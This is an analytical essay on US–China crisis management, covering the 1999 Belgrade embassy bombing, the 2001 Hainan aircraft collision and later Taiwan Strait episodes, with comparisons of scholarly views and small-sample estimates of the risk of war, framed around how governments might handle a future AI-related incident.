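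It also looked suspicious that this was the only target in the campaign that the CIA had selected. In *Bombs over Belgrade* (War on the Rocks, 2019), Tom Fox, an American army officer, gives the official reason that the Pentagon feared it would run out of good targets and asked the agency for suggestions. He also describes the most serious challenge to the American account, a November 1999 report in the British newspaper *The Observer* that the United States had bombed the embassy on purpose because it was relaying messages for a Serb militia. American and British officials denied the report, and according to Fox there has been little inquiry since that could settle the matter.

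The safeguards could all have failed at once by accident, despite sceptics' doubts, because they were not separate. The databases had copied from one another, as Pickering admitted, so a single missed update was enough to disable them all. This weakens his argument to the Chinese that a conspiracy was inconceivable because the errors had occurred in three independent areas. One person who deliberately chose the wrong building would have needed no accomplices, since the checks would have failed anyway, though Pickering said investigators had found no evidence of such a person. His stronger argument was that Washington wanted China's help in the Security Council to end the war in Kosovo, and bombing its embassy would make that help harder to get.

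A government whose AI system had done serious harm abroad would, much like Pickering, have to describe a chain of technical failures inside secret systems that the other side could not inspect. In 1999 the American government admitted within a day that it had dropped the bombs and sent a full explanation within six weeks, but neither step persuaded Chinese officials that the bombing was a mistake.

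### Payment without agreement

The two governments agreed on payments anyway. On 30 July the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the wounded and the families of the dead. American officials insisted on calling this a "voluntary humanitarian payment" to avoid admitting legal liability, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry called it compensation. On 16 December the two sides agreed that Washington would seek $28 million from Congress for the embassy building and that China would pay $2.87 million for the damage to American missions if the American payment was made.

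In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. China rejected this too and again demanded punishment, although according to Dumbaugh the December agreement had rested on the presumption that China would make no more such demands. American officials considered the matter closed. Twenty years later, Fox found that Americans had largely forgotten the bombing, while people in China remembered it vividly and mostly thought it was deliberate.

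### Hainan, April 2001

The collision had a longer build-up. From the second half of 2000 the United States flew four or five surveillance missions a week off the Chinese coast. Chinese officers had complained at a meeting in Honolulu that May that the flights came too close and might cause trouble. The Americans answered that the planes were in international airspace. In December Chinese pilots began intercepting the flights more aggressively, and Washington protested that month and again in January. Neither government changed what it was doing in response to the other's warnings.

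At 9.07 a.m. on 1 April 2001, one of two Chinese F-8 fighters struck a US Navy EP-3 about 70 miles from Hainan, an island off China's southern coast. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3, a propeller plane about the size of a Boeing 737, fell 5,000 to 8,000 feet before its pilot, Shane Osborn, regained control. He landed at Lingshui, a Chinese naval air base on Hainan, 26 minutes after the collision, with all 24 people on board unhurt.

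China said the American plane had suddenly turned into the fighter, while American officials said the plane was flying straight and level on autopilot. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) concluded that Wang had apparently misjudged a close pass meant to impress or intimidate the crew. This explanation is more convincing because Wang's fighter had flown dangerously close before. A video from January showed it within 20 feet of an American plane and struggling to hold its speed, and another time Wang flew close enough to show a crew his email address on a sheet of paper. Wu doubts what the Chinese military had told its country's negotiators, because they stopped dwelling on the cause once talks were under way.

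### The first three days

Prueher, the Pacific commander in 1996, was now the American ambassador in Beijing. He asked for a meeting as soon as he heard about the collision, but nobody at the Foreign Ministry was available. Most senior leaders were out of town planting trees. ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) includes an account by Darryl Johnson, who helped run the State Department's response. He thought the Foreign Ministry had no equivalent of the department's round-the-clock operations centre.

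Assistant Foreign Minister Zhou Wenzhong finally received Prueher that evening, ten to twelve hours after the collision. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I*, Prueher recalls that Zhou accused the Americans of invading China's airspace, ramming its plane and landing without permission, and said they owed an apology and reparations. Prueher disagreed with all five points. A former navy pilot, he told Zhou that a slow aircraft could not overtake a fast one.

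The US Pacific Command had already posted a public statement, at about three in the afternoon Beijing time, asking China to respect the plane's integrity, help with repairs and return the aircraft and crew. Tang complains in his memoir that it did not mention the missing pilot. Blair, whose command issued the statement, and Bonfili attribute the haste partly to the hour. It was the middle of the night in Washington, and officials there did not yet have all the facts or an agreed policy. Wu thinks the statement ruled out a quiet settlement. But if Johnson remembers correctly, American television had begun running the story hours earlier.

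Over the next two days the presidents made matters worse. On 2 April George W. Bush, ten weeks into his presidency, said publicly that he was troubled by how slowly China was granting access to the crew. Chinese officials took this as a threat. On 3 April Jiang said that the United States must accept full responsibility, apologise and end its surveillance flights along the coast. Bush replied that the accident could undermine hopes for a productive relationship. An American officer first saw the crew at around midnight that night. The Foreign Ministry had promised access earlier, and Johnson's colleagues concluded that its promises did not necessarily bind the Chinese military.

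Both governments then gave the problem to their diplomats. The White House put the State Department in charge and asked the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, to keep quiet. Jiang left on 4 April for a long tour of Latin America. Tang (2009), in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*, says that Jiang had left Hu Jintao in charge. The two sides exchanged drafts almost daily while Jiang was abroad, so Johnson cannot be right in remembering that the process virtually stopped until Jiang came back.

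According to Zhang Tuosheng, Chinese leaders had by now divided their demands into three steps. China would release the crew in return for an apology, then deal with the aircraft, and then press its demands for an end to the flights and compensation for its losses. This sequence probably did more than anything else to make a settlement possible. Washington was never going to give up the flights, and once the crew's release no longer depended on them, the two sides only had to agree on wording.

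### The letter of two sorries

Secretary of State Colin Powell expressed regret for the pilot's death on 4 April, and Bush did so the next day. China wanted a *daoqian*, a formal apology that implies responsibility, but Powell said publicly that the United States had nothing to apologise for. Johnson told a Chinese diplomat that the United States had apologised and paid for the bombing in Belgrade because it was at fault, but that it was not at fault this time. The plain apology of 1999 had made a second one harder to give, because another apology would have sounded like another admission of fault.

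Zhou and Prueher met eleven times between 5 and 10 April, and by Tang's count the Americans produced six drafts of a letter for Prueher to sign. His memoir is openly partisan, and he presents the whole exchange as a struggle that China won, but he gives the fullest account of how the wording moved:

- The first draft, on 5 April, expressed only concern about the pilot. China sent it back.
- The second expressed regret to Wang's family and friends, and said that the United States could not apologise for the accident.
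- The third came with a warning that Bush had approved it and would allow no more changes. China asked for more changes.
- The fourth added a condition that China let the plane leave by 7 May, which the Chinese side refused to discuss.
- The fifth, on 8 April, dropped the condition and introduced the words "very sorry". The sixth made small revisions.

Zhang describes the same movement more briefly, from "regret" to "sorry" to "very sorry".

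Prueher delivered the letter on 11 April. It expressed "sincere regret" over the missing pilot and aircraft, and said that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the EP-3's entry into Chinese airspace and landing without verbal clearance. The letter did not apologise for the collision or the surveillance. It proposed a meeting on 18 April about the accident and the return of the plane, and "acknowledged", without committing the United States to anything, that China intended to bring up the surveillance flights there.

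The two governments agreed only on the English text. Tang translated "very sorry" as *qianyi*, which his translator says can also mean an apology, and he calls the document a letter of apology throughout. Powell had explained on television three days earlier that Americans could be sorry for a widow's loss without accepting responsibility for it. Each government could therefore tell its public that it had got its way without saying anything flatly untrue about the letter. China said it was releasing the crew on humanitarian grounds, and they flew out on the morning of 12 April after 11 days.

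Public anger had put pressure on both sides during the talks. Relatives of the crew tied yellow ribbons to trees, six congressional delegations cancelled trips to China, and Henry Hyde, a senior Republican in the House, called the crew hostages, a word the Bush administration avoided. In Beijing, the party's propaganda department issued instructions on 3 April for media coverage, according to Zhang, and the government forbade students to demonstrate. Wu regards this as a lesson from 1999.

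### Taking the plane home in pieces

The meeting on 18 and 19 April settled nothing. The Pentagon led the American delegation, but China sent its Foreign Ministry and refused to hold the talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. On 7 May the United States resumed its surveillance flights. American engineers thought the EP-3 could be repaired and flown out. China refused to let it fly home because, as Tang puts it, that would be acting as if there had never been any incident.

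The two sides agreed in late May to take the US plane apart. Technicians from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, cut off the tail, wings and engines, and a chartered Russian cargo plane carried away the last of it on 3 July. The contract was worth up to $5.8 million. China also billed the United States about $1 million, which included the cost of holding the crew. The Pentagon offered $34,567, which it called non-negotiable, and China rejected the offer.

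### How far the two cases follow one sequence

These events may seem to follow a single pattern: an accident, a silence, a public demand for an apology, ambiguous wording, a release and a slow repair. If the two governments generally behaved this way, officials facing an AI accident would have a rough idea of what to expect.

| Stage | Belgrade, 1999 | Hainan, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 7 May; Chinese leaders think it deliberate | 1 April; both governments think it an accident |
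| Silence | Jiang takes no call from Clinton until 14 May | No Chinese official meets the ambassador for ten to twelve hours |
| Public demand | Four demands on 10 May | Apology, responsibility and an end to the flights by 3 April |
| Ambiguous wording | Plain apology; ambiguity over the payments | "Very sorry", 11 April |
| Release | No captives | Crew leaves on 12 April |
| Delayed repair | Property settlement in December | Aircraft gone by July; bill never agreed |

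The 2001 collision fits the stages well, as expected, since they read like a description of it. The 1999 Belgrade bombing fits only partly. China demanded an apology and relations recovered slowly, but the silence had a different cause. In 2001 the Chinese system seems to have been slow to gather facts and reach a position. In 1999 the government protested within hours and summoned the ambassador the same day, but Jiang chose not to speak to Clinton. American officials might not be able to tell these two kinds of silence apart, yet they call for different responses. More information might shorten a silence like the one in 2001, but the one in 1999 lasted until Washington had made some concessions.

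The ambiguity also came at a different point in the two crises. Clinton's apology in 1999 was plain, but it did not end the dispute, which was over whether the bombing was intentional. The useful ambiguity came later, in a payment that the United States called humanitarian and China called compensation. The settlements of both crises let each side keep its own account of what had happened. China eased the tension in 1999 by taking Clinton's call and ending the protests, but it was not holding anything that Washington urgently needed back, as it was when it held the aircraft's crew in 2001.

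The sequence therefore mainly describes 2001, and 1999 fits only parts of it. The two cases are also not independent, since Chinese officials kept students off the streets in 2001 because of what had happened in 1999, and American officials compared the second apology with the first.

### Why neither side turned to force

In 1999, Chinese leaders believed that someone in the American government had attacked their embassy and killed their citizens, yet they limited their response to protests, demands and suspended talks. A belief that the other side acted deliberately is evidently not enough to produce a military response. The restraint in 2001 is easier to explain, because both sides regarded the collision as an accident. Chinese leaders concluded from their first reports that it was not deliberate and that they should settle it quickly, according to Wu, and Powell insisted from the start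 on the word "accident".

Several things probably held China's leaders back. They thought the most likely culprits were "rogue elements" in the American military and intelligence services, so they did not have to conclude that Clinton had chosen to attack China. They had invested heavily in the relationship with the United States and still wanted to join the World Trade Organization. They also had no obvious way to retaliate against an air campaign in Europe by a much stronger military. The bombing was over by the time they heard of it, and nothing suggested that another attack would follow. Their decision would have been harder if the damage had been continuing, as it might be with an AI agent still disrupting a power grid.

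In 2001 the United States was the side with a reason to consider force, because China was holding 24 Americans. The Pentagon ordered three destroyers returning from the Gulf to move closer to Hainan, and Blair reportedly proposed sending carriers as well. The White House rejected his proposal and withdrew the destroyers on 3 April, before the serious bargaining began. An attack could not have freed the crew safely, and American officials had reason to expect that diplomacy would, because China wanted an apology and had no other use for the crew. The Chinese military stayed in the background too. China's Defense Ministry made no statement until 4 April, and the Congressional Research Service notes that even then it did not demand an apology or an end to the flights.

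Luck played a larger part than either government acknowledges in its account. The EP-3 nearly crashed, which would have left Bush dealing with the deaths of all 24 people on board after months of formal warnings about Chinese pilots. In 1999 crowds attacked the embassy in Beijing with the ambassador inside and set fire to the consul general's house in Chengdu, but no American diplomat died.

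## Three views of what the record shows

Writers on these crises reach three different conclusions. Some find grounds for confidence, because leaders on both sides repeatedly chose restraint. Others see a warning, because the crises ended well despite poor management. A third group thinks AI changes so much that the old cases are the wrong comparison. Few writers fit entirely into one group, and their texts are often more guarded than these summaries.

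### Grounds for confidence

Sulmaan Wasif Khan, a historian at Tufts University, takes a hopeful view. His *Foreign Affairs* essay *Avoiding War Between America and China* (2018) argues that people's decisions kept the peace in all three crises. He draws this emphasis on individual decisions from Christopher Clark's history of how the First World War began. Khan thinks American and Chinese leaders could make similarly good decisions again.

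Khan's most interesting example is 1996, because communication did so little good. The two governments kept talking and stated their intentions, as crisis managers are supposed to, yet China still fired missiles near Taiwan and the United States still sent carriers. Khan thinks the crisis didn't get worse because the United States kept its carriers out of the strait and China stopped testing missiles. Each side decided without knowing what the other would do next.

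The American decision supports his argument well. Perry wanted to send a carrier group through the strait and two senior officers opposed him, so the decision could have gone the other way. The Chinese decision is more doubtful. Swaine notes in the Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* that many Chinese deny that Beijing cut its displays short and say the military completed everything it had planned. If they are right, China's restraint was part of the original plan and not the result of a later decision to stop.

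For 1999 and 2001, Khan puts more weight on what the two countries wanted from each other. China broke off talks on joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) after the embassy bombing. In August Jiang offered to resume them if Clinton wrote a formal letter of apology. Clinton's letter arrived on 27 August, and the talks restarted in September. In 2001, after talking to Kenneth Lieberthal, a former White House official who happened to be in Beijing, Prueher stopped blaming the Chinese and concentrated on getting the crew home. China was still waiting for decisions on its Olympic bid and its WTO membership. Khan concludes that each side should leave the other a dignified way out and remember how much else they need from each other.

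Sceptics reply that China backed down because it was weak and a war would have been suicidal, and that it is no longer weak. Khan answers that a war would still be suicidal, and that people often do suicidal things anyway. The second point counts against the sceptics' explanation of the past, but it also means that leaders may go to war even when it would be ruinous.

Although Khan holds this view, he thinks a peaceful outcome was not "even likely" in any of the three crises and that the good decisions needed some luck. If peace had less than an even chance each time, and the crises were independent, the chance of three peaceful endings was below one in eight. Either the two countries were very lucky or Khan exaggerates the danger. His argument would be stronger if he claimed only that war was possible and that good decisions helped to prevent it.

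The other reason for confidence is the assumption behind Godek and Elmgren's proposal, that the two governments can sustain narrow, regular talks on reducing risk. *Risky Competition* (2022), an International Crisis Group study based partly on interviews with experts in both countries, contains some evidence for this. The two militaries had met almost every year since 1998 to discuss safety at sea, and there had been no major incident since 2001. Some of the experts said the talks and the rules that grew out of them had helped make encounters between the two sides' ships and planes more professional.

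The Crisis Group also describes a success in October 2020. Rumours had spread in Beijing that President Trump would attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea to help his re-election, and the Chinese military had raised its readiness. American officials told their Chinese counterparts directly that no attack was coming. Later that month a Chinese defence spokesperson said that the United States had no intention of creating a military crisis.

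But the regular maritime safety meetings often turned into arguments about the agenda, and one stopped the meeting planned for December 2020. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel draws on experience as an American diplomat to warn that earlier talks turned into airings of grievances or were derailed by unrelated disputes. There is good evidence that such talks can last for decades, but much less that they achieve anything when relations are bad.

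### A warning

Swaine agrees with Khan that leaders on both sides generally tried to avoid fighting. He thinks they learned from at least one disaster. In 1950 American leaders thought China was bluffing when it warned them not to advance into North Korea, and the two countries went to war. During the Vietnam War American leaders took similar warnings seriously, and the two governments reached a tacit understanding that China would stay out if the United States limited its involvement. Swaine describes the 1995–96 crisis as effectively managed, partly because some of the officials had known each other for years.

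He worries about how little the two governments have done to prepare for the next crisis. He calls the existing arrangements "grossly inadequate" because they are mostly meant to prevent accidents between ships and aircraft. They do little to prepare the senior leaders who would have to decide what to do after an accident and may badly misread the other side.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from simulated crises, in which former officials and scholars from both countries play the two governments. In one that Swaine took part in, the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the centre of the crisis to calm things down. To the Americans' complete surprise, the Chinese team took this as an escalation, because the carrier was now out of range of Chinese missiles but its aircraft could still reach the fight.

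The International Crisis Group describes another exercise, in which Chinese forces accidentally shot down an American reconnaissance plane during a live-fire drill. The organisers told only the Chinese team that it was an accident. The Chinese players gave few details in their first call because they assumed the Americans already knew what had happened. The American players thought the Chinese team was hiding something and began to wonder whether the attack was deliberate. The Chinese players explained that it was an accident only when asked directly. Players in a simulation have little to lose, so these exercises are better evidence of how people misread each other than of what governments would do next. But a government whose AI system had caused damage abroad could easily make the same mistake of assuming the other side already knew what had happened.

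The Crisis Group thought that after another collision like the one in 2001, President Biden would have much less room than Bush did to be flexible about who was at fault. It still considered full-scale war unlikely and worried more about a long, dangerous political crisis.

The claim that the two governments failed to apply the lessons of the past rests largely on events in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Three months earlier, the Crisis Group had urged the two defence ministers to resume all their working-level talks. China responded to the visit by cancelling several sets of military talks, according to Elmgren and Koh. It also did not use the Defense Telephone Link, a phone line between the two militaries. More than twenty years of setting up channels had not solved the problem the two sides had in 1999.

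Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, draws a similar lesson in *U.S.–China Relations in the Tank* (2022). He argues that American policymakers are gravely underprepared for the crises this rivalry will keep producing, and he calls the existing mechanisms for managing them "embryonic, frequently ignored or bypassed". China responded to Pelosi's visit by firing missiles over Taiwan, some of which landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone, and by sending more than 200 aircraft and 50 ships towards the island.

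But Mazarr's account doesn't support the idea that Washington had learned nothing. The Biden administration condemned China's actions but didn't send forces to confront it. Mazarr thinks this might have been "quietly brilliant", though he worries that it let China set a new standard for intimidating Taiwan. He suspects that the administration held back partly because an American official had set off the crisis. American officials kept quiet in the autumn of 1995 for much the same reason, and Chinese leaders misread them. Washington did show restraint in 2022, so the failure was mainly one of communication.

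These writers also draw on different evidence. Mazarr takes his lessons from the Cold War, in which he thinks the United States succeeded partly by choosing not to respond to every Soviet move. Swaine draws on the three crises but leaves August 2022 off his list of major crises. Their shared conclusion that the two governments are badly prepared has fairly broad support. It is less certain that officials ignored the particular lessons of 1995–2001.

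### The wrong comparison

The third group of writers starts with how AI might affect a crisis, then asks which parts of history are relevant. They think AI would change the speed of events, the stakes and the people involved.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race to build AI far more capable than people would hasten the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. The superpowers took decades to develop procedures for managing the risk of nuclear war, and nothing comparable exists for AI of this kind. Military strength would also be harder to judge, so each side might enter a confrontation believing it would win.

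The case about stakes comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which describes two levels of advantage that advanced AI might give a country. At the lower level, the country could overpower its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their infrastructure. At the higher level, a "strategic monopoly", even nuclear weapons would no longer protect the rivals. The paper compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and says that a country facing it might consider sabotage.

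*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) advises the US government to prepare for a nuclear-armed adversary that threatens attacks, up to nuclear strikes, because it believes an American-led project is close to a decisive advantage. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Diplomats' skill in choosing between "regret" and "sorry" in 2001 would be little guide to how leaders would act if they believed their country's survival was at stake.

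The people involved would be different too. The pilots and missile crews of the earlier crises all worked for one of the two governments. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that private companies are driving the development of the most advanced AI. It expects no equivalent of Trinity, the first nuclear test, in 1945, to focus both governments on the danger at once. After an AI incident, a government might have to ask a company what had happened before it could explain it to the other side.

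Kempkey and colleagues' argument about the Cold War bears most directly on the historical record. They argue that a long peace can come from managing a high risk well. As evidence of the risk, they cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms from American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, each of which someone had to assess before ruling out an attack. In another case, a rushed alert at an American missile base left a single crew physically able to launch nuclear missiles, though it had no authority to do so. If leaders had hours to decide then and have only seconds in future, similar errors could be much more dangerous.

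Applying their figures to China raises a problem, however. By a great-power war, Kempkey and colleagues mean one between the United States and the Soviet Union, and they say that none of the Cold War's smaller conflicts escalated into one. But American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, in a war that Kempkey and colleagues describe as having begun as a civil conflict. They also concede that AI could improve early warning and communication. They are more confident that AI would raise the risk than about the size of the overall increase, which they accept may be small.

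These writers still draw on history. Hendrycks and colleagues cite American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Rendall and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis to show that a government may risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, although they also give reasons to doubt that anyone would start a preventive war over AI. Their disagreement with the other two groups is largely about which past cases to use, since they think the nuclear rivalry is more relevant than an aircraft collision.

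### Where the views meet and where they conflict

The first two views are easy to combine. Elmgren helped write both the hopeful proposal for regular talks and the earlier piece about unanswered hotlines. The two are consistent, because governments may attend routine meetings for years and still refuse to answer a hotline in a crisis. Khan and Mazarr also make similar recommendations. Khan wants officials from both countries to study past crises together, and Mazarr wants Washington to offer a joint review after each new one.

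How much the third view conflicts with the other two depends on the kind of crisis. If an autonomous aircraft hit a manned one, the two governments would have many of the same arguments over blame and apologies as in 2001, even if it was harder to establish what happened. The older cases would be much less useful if one government believed its rival was weeks away from a strategic monopoly.

It is even possible for all three views to be right. Leaders may sincerely want to avoid war and have poor means of managing a crisis, while AI gives them less time to make up for it. The views conflict when someone uses the peaceful record to estimate the danger of the next crisis. How far that is justified depends on six questions:

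1. How much can so few crises tell us? Three peaceful endings could reflect good decisions, good luck or a low risk of war from the start.
2. Do the two countries share a practice of crisis management? If they don't, one side may take the other's restraint for weakness, or for preparation to attack.
3. Will there be time? The settlement that freed the American crew in 2001 took 11 days and six drafts of a letter.
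4. Would either side want to strike first? Fear of a rival's breakthrough could give a government a reason to attack even if it had no wish for war.
5. Do the conditions of 1995–2001 still hold? China was much weaker then, and it badly wanted to join the World Trade Organization.
6. Are there closer precedents? The candidates include incidents involving drones, cyber intrusions, disputes over technology companies and the trade confrontation of 2025.

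## How many crises there have been, and what the count can support

Three crises are too few to show how dangerous a fourth would be. Several scholars have drawn up longer lists, but they disagree about which cases belong, and going back to 1950 adds the Korean War.

### Nine crises since 1949

In the Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss*, Swaine lists nine major political-military crises since the founding of the People's Republic of China. Six are the wars in Korea and Vietnam and four confrontations over Taiwan, in 1954, 1958, 1995 and 1996. The other three are the embassy bombing of 1999, the aircraft collision of 2001 and the war scare of October 2020. His 2006 volume treats 1995 and 1996 as one crisis, which would reduce the count to eight.

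Swaine uses the usual criteria of threatened interests, limited time and a heightened probability of military conflict, but he also counts events that severely disrupt the two countries' relations and the wider order instead of raising the probability of conflict. He added this alternative himself because he thinks some events need careful handling even without a prospect of fighting. It allows him to include the events of 1999 and 2001, which in 2006 he had classed as near crises. It also means that the nine cases did not all carry a similar risk of war. Swaine thinks only the approach to the Korean War carried a high likelihood of major conflict.

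The danger also varied a good deal among the other eight. In March 1955 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, talked publicly about using tactical nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan. Later that month Eisenhower received an intelligence estimate that even these weapons might cause 12 to 14 million casualties on the mainland. Nobody threatened anything comparable in 1999 or 2001.

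Vietnam is hard to classify. Swaine writes that two of the nine crises led to direct military conflict, apparently meaning Korea and Vietnam, but he also says the United States avoided direct conflict with China in Vietnam by respecting Chinese warnings. The second statement fits the rest of his account better, so the calculations below count Korea as the only war between the two countries.

### Candidates for a longer list

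The introduction to the same paper names two serious crises that are not among the nine. One was a dispute in 2007 and 2008 over two referendums proposed by Taiwan's government, both of which failed. The other was a near collision in March 2009 between Chinese vessels and the *Impeccable*, an American naval ship.

The *Impeccable* incident grew out of the same legal disagreement as the 2001 collision, over China's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea beyond its territorial waters where it controls the resources. According to a 2009 Carnegie Endowment commentary, Washington held that international law permits military surveillance there, while Beijing called the activity unlawful and said it had repeatedly demanded an end to it.

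August 2022 is the strongest candidate. Biden and Xi Jinping spoke for two hours on 28 July, shortly before Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and China warned the United States not to "play with fire". The Chinese exercises that followed ran from 2 to 10 August, according to Choong, with live fire from 4 to 7 August. China declared six exercise zones around the island, covering more sea than the closure areas of 1995–96. It also imposed sanctions on Taiwan and attacked Taiwanese government websites. The United States sent forces to the region, including a small aircraft carrier.

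Choong concludes that the two countries avoided conflict despite poor communication, so the August 2022 episode ended peacefully but adds no evidence that crisis management works. He also thinks China had planned its response well in advance. That makes the episode more like March 1996 than like an accident, and the planning may have made it safer, since each side had some idea of what was coming. The episode surely disrupted relations as much as the 2001 collision did, and by Swaine's definition it belongs on the list at least as much.

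Other people might add China's seizure of an American underwater drone in 2016, or the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023. By a stricter standard, there might have been no crises since 1995. Ross called the confrontation of 1995–96 the closest the two countries had come to a crisis since the early 1960s, which suggests that he did not think it quite was one.

### How two databases would count them

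Political scientists have tried to make such decisions less personal by writing down rules and applying them to every country. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16*, the latest edition of the dataset behind Rao's figure of 17 percent, covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. The project's rules are based on what a country's leaders perceived at the time.

Of the three main cases, 1995–96 has the best claim to being a crisis under these rules. Iakhnis and James include the 2001 collision in their separate list of near crises. The list has only one other case between the United States and China, a kidnapping of an American embassy employee in November 1959 that was over by the next day. It runs to 2015 but doesn't include the *Impeccable* or the referendums.

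Researchers using the project's data have also identified 109 "one-sided" crises between 1918 and 1994, in which one government believed it was in a crisis and its adversary did not. Governments behaved differently in these than in two-sided crises. October 2020 looks like a one-sided crisis, because Chinese leaders feared an attack that Washington was not planning. A crisis over a feared AI breakthrough could begin the same way, with one government preparing for the worst while the other did not know anything was wrong.

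The second database, the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, uses a different test. It covers cases from 1816 to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force short of war against another. What leaders felt is irrelevant, but the force must be "explicitly directed" at the other state's government, forces, property or territory. The embassy bombing destroyed Chinese government property, but the United States said its military had been aiming at a Yugoslav building. Whether the bombing fits the definition therefore depends on whether the embassy was the intended target, which the two governments never agreed on.

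*Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Confrontation Truly Dyadic, Dyad-Year (MIC-TDD) Data* (Gibler and Miller 2023), which uses a revised version of the dispute data, reports 51 confrontation-years between the United States and China from 1816 to 2014. That is the eighth-highest total for any pair of countries; the United States and Russia had 61. A confrontation that lasted four years counts four times, and the period begins long before the People's Republic was founded. Still, a list of three or nine crises is clearly a selection from a much longer history of threats and shows of force.

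Counting crises by fixed rules still requires judgment. *Steps to War Assignment and Instructions*, a teaching exercise, includes a table of wars that lists the "First Taiwan Strait Crisis" as running from February 1953 to June 1957, with the United States on Taiwan's side and between 7,001 and 12,040 deaths. That total covers all the parties, so it does not show that American and Chinese forces fought each other on a large scale. But anyone counting from this table would find a second US–China war, while Swaine treats the same episode as a crisis that ended without war.

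| Event | Among Swaine's nine? | Other classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | Yes | A war by any count |
| Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 | Yes | Full crisis in Swaine's 2006 chapter; part of a war in *Steps to War Assignment and Instructions* |
| Taiwan Strait, 1958 | Yes | Full crisis in 2006 |
| Embassy kidnapping, 1959 | No | Near crisis for Iakhnis and James |
| Vietnam War | Yes | Both crisis and war in 2006 |
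| Taiwan Strait, 1995–96 | Yes, as two | One full crisis in 2006; not quite a crisis for Ross |
| Belgrade, 1999 | Yes | Near crisis in 2006; missing from the near-crisis list |
| Hainan, 2001 | Yes | Near crisis in 2006 and for Iakhnis and James |
| Referendums, 2007–08 | No | A serious crisis in the same paper's introduction |
| *Impeccable*, 2009 | No | A serious crisis in the same paper's introduction |
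| War scare, October 2020 | Yes | Apparently one-sided |
| Taiwan Strait, August 2022 | No | A crisis for Choong |

### Whether Korea belongs

Korea matters more than any other entry because it is the only crisis in the record that led to war. Someone who classifies it only as a war can easily leave it out of a count of crises, and will then find that no crisis led to war.

*Counting Wars in Nuclear Monopoly*, an appendix to a study of wars between countries with and without nuclear weapons, shows one way to avoid this. The appendix counts three militarised disputes between the United States and China in 1949 and 1950, one of which became the Korean War. It leaves out the disputes of 1951 to 1953, since two countries that are already fighting cannot escalate to war. Many similar studies record only one dispute per pair of countries per year. Under that rule, the two disputes that began in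 1950 would count as one, and the Korean War would be one case in two instead of one in three.

The usual argument for leaving Korea out is that the world has changed since 1950, when China had no nuclear weapons and no direct line to Washington, and American troops were advancing towards its border. Excluding Korea because China had no nuclear weapons would also mean excluding the Taiwan crises of 1954 and 1958, leaving six of Swaine's nine crises. Both Taiwan crises ended peacefully, so dropping only the war would be choosing cases by their outcome.

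A better reason to keep the Korean War on the list is that it widened partly because American leaders thought China was bluffing, and General Douglas MacArthur disregarded intelligence that Chinese troops were massing on the border. A government could make the same mistake today if its rival threatened to attack a data centre. Korea is a poor guide to an accident like the one in 2001, when neither side had an army advancing, but it belongs on a list used to estimate the general danger of crises between these two governments.

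### The arithmetic of small samples

The simplest way to estimate the risk is to divide wars by crises. For the three cases since 1995 the answer is zero, which is plainly too confident, because three safe crossings do not show that a road is harmless. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, corrects for this by adding one imaginary war and one imaginary peaceful ending to the record:

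estimated risk per crisis = (wars + 1) / (crises + 2)

No wars in three crises gives 1/5, or 20 percent. The rule follows from assuming, before looking at any cases, that every possible rate of war from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, named after the British scientist Harold Jeffreys, starts with more weight on rates near the two extremes. In practice it adds half a case of each kind:

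estimated risk per crisis = (wars + ½) / (crises + 1)

This gives 0.5/4, or 12.5 percent. Neither figure measures the danger. With no cases, both formulas give 50 percent, which hardly anyone would believe about a US–China crisis, and three cases are too few to move the estimate very far from that arbitrary starting point.

Another approach is to find the highest risk that the record has not made implausible. By convention, a risk is implausible if it would produce a record this peaceful less than 5 percent of the time. When there have been no wars, the limit comes from solving:

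(1 − risk)^crises = 0.05

The three US–China crises since 1995 ended peacefully, but at 95 percent confidence that record rules out only a risk of war above about 63 percent per crisis. At that risk, each crisis would have a 37 percent chance of ending peacefully, and the chance of all three doing so would be about 5 percent (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). For a record with one war, the calculation adds the chance of exactly one war to the chance of none.

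The twelve cases without a war are the eight on Swaine's list other than Korea, plus the referendums, the *Impeccable*, August 2022 and the balloon.

| Record | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wars in 3 | 20% | 12.5% | 63% |
| 1 war in 9 (Swaine's list) | 18% | 15% | 43% |
| No wars in 12 (longer list without Korea) | 7% | 4% | 22% |
| 1 war in 13 (longer list with Korea) | 13% | 11% | 32% |

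Laplace's rule gives almost the same estimate for three crises without a war as for nine with one. The first estimate is high because there is so little evidence, and the second because there was a war. Including Korea nearly doubles the estimate for the longer list. Counting Vietnam as a second war on Swaine's list would raise the estimate from 18 percent to 27 and the upper bound to 55. If we keep only his six cases from after the 1950s, Laplace's rule gives 12.5 percent, with an upper bound of 39.

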